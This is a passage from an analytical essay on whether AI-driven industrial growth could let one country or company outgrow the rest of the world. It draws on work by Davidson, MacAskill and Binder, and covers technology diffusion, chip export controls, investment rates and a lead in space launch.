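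The same acceleration can also help the rival. If growth speeds up with the amount a country has already built, a rival that starts with four times as many machines is two doublings ahead, which exactly matches the leader's gain from a two-year head start. Acceleration therefore magnifies whichever advantage is larger at the start, so it would help an AI leader only if it had already passed its rival in production, and would otherwise be disastrous for it.

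### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson takes acceleration to its extreme in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries have doubled their output about every 30 years in recent history, so a country eight times as large as another has tended to stay eight times as large. Once output can buy more labour in the form of robots and AI, larger economies could grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson illustrates this with a curve for output at time t:

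Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. If an economy of size 1 takes a year to double, one of size 2 takes six months. The larger economy's share of the world total would keep rising and could in principle reach 99 percent without the country attacking anyone.

Trade among other countries is one obstacle to the AI leader outgrowing them. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if the countries producing the rest traded with each other, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already have more than half. But manufacturing is a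 better measure of the capacity to make weapons than total output, and the American-led group has only about 40 percent of world manufacturing by value added.

No country makes everything it needs. Davidson supposes that if the leader stopped trading, output everywhere might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level. If output later doubled every year or faster, the leader could soon recover, so it might accept the loss or threaten to stop trading to get favourable terms.

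Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. AI can design a robot in California, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to the owners of those resources. A German firm, for example, would use an American model to guide its workers in converting an existing factory to make robots. The robots and the factories they built next would then be in Germany. If Washington banned such sales, American AI companies would lose much of their revenue, and Chinese AI companies might take their customers.

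Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. The most likely version is an alliance of the United States and its partners that extends today's controls on AI chips and cuts authoritarian countries off from advanced AI. That would at least keep the German factory on the leader's side, but it would constrain China much less, since China has its own factories and models.

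Davidson also asks whether a single company could do it. A company with $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month lead would have to double that capital every month to pass the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. At one doubling a year, it would have $1.7 trillion by the end of that lead. Davidson later judged such fast growth more plausible for a company whose AI had already improved itself far beyond human level.

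A country whose economy outgrew the rest of the world's would still face nuclear deterrence, as the United States does from Russia, whose economy is about a fifteenth the size of the US economy.

### Can a rival copy fast enough?

A commenter on Davidson's essay argued that copying would be too slow to matter. If AI sped up the leader's research a hundredfold, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary research. Engineers in another country might still need months to take a new product apart and work out how to make it, and by then the leader would have replaced it. Spying would also get harder, because few people would know anything worth stealing once AI did the research.

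Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too, whether they bought it from American companies or used a Chinese model. Someone copying a technology also starts with clues that an inventor lacks, such as a finished product, so AI ought to speed up copying at least as much as invention. They disagreed mainly over whether other countries would get comparable AI in time. The commenter thought the leader would keep its best models for itself and might use them to slow everyone else down. Davidson replied that self-improvement in software must eventually level off, and that if industrial growth still had years to run, other countries would have time to catch up.

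The commenter makes a stronger case about designs than about output. In Binder's simulation, the leader couldn't double its electricity in two years, so after six months of research at a hundred times the normal speed, it might have designs 50 years ahead of anyone else's but roughly the same number of power stations as before. Those designs could include machines that reproduce much faster than any Binder considers, in which case the commenter would be right. Otherwise, a rival would have several years to copy the designs or build its own robots.

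### Losing the race in AI and winning the one in industry

An authoritarian government might do better in industrial growth than in AI research. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether such a state could lose the race to advanced AI but still become the dominant industrial power. It could clear land without lengthy planning disputes, hold down consumption and order companies to share factories. Democracies may also regulate robots more strictly. Binder warns that if the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base.

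A country could expand production much faster by holding down consumption. In Binder's simulation, with plants that run around the clock and no construction delays, electricity output doubles in 2.6 years if the country invests half of its income and in a little under six years if it invests a fifth. Binder also compares two economies of equal size that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output after two years. China already invests around 40 percent of its output, roughly double the American share.

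China would still need AI good enough to run the robots and enough chips to run the AI. Binder's central estimate is that a server with eight high-end chips can replace about 130 workers. Replacing 100 million workers would take around six million such chips, which would be hard to get under export controls. These figures are very uncertain, because estimates of how much computing it takes to match a human brain vary by four orders of magnitude. But they suggest that the leader's best way to slow an industrial explosion in China would be to restrict chips, since China already has the factories.

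Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the idea that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of 30 years' more technology, enough for military dominance. That estimate would be far too high for a country that grew in the way Binder describes. Binder's economy doubles by building more of the machines that existed in 2017, so it would have twice as many weapons but not better ones. To gain 30 years of technology, the country would also need research, where the state with better AI has the advantage. If China won only the industrial race, it would have far more weapons than the United States, but they would be of older design. The same is true today on a smaller scale.

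In November 2026 Forethought released an interview about whether the United States could make up for its manufacturing gap with a lead in space. SpaceX could give the country about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. That might help the United States put missile interceptors in orbit or keep rivals out of space. But factories on Earth would have to build the interceptors and rockets, so a lead in space would still depend on the country's industrial base for many years.
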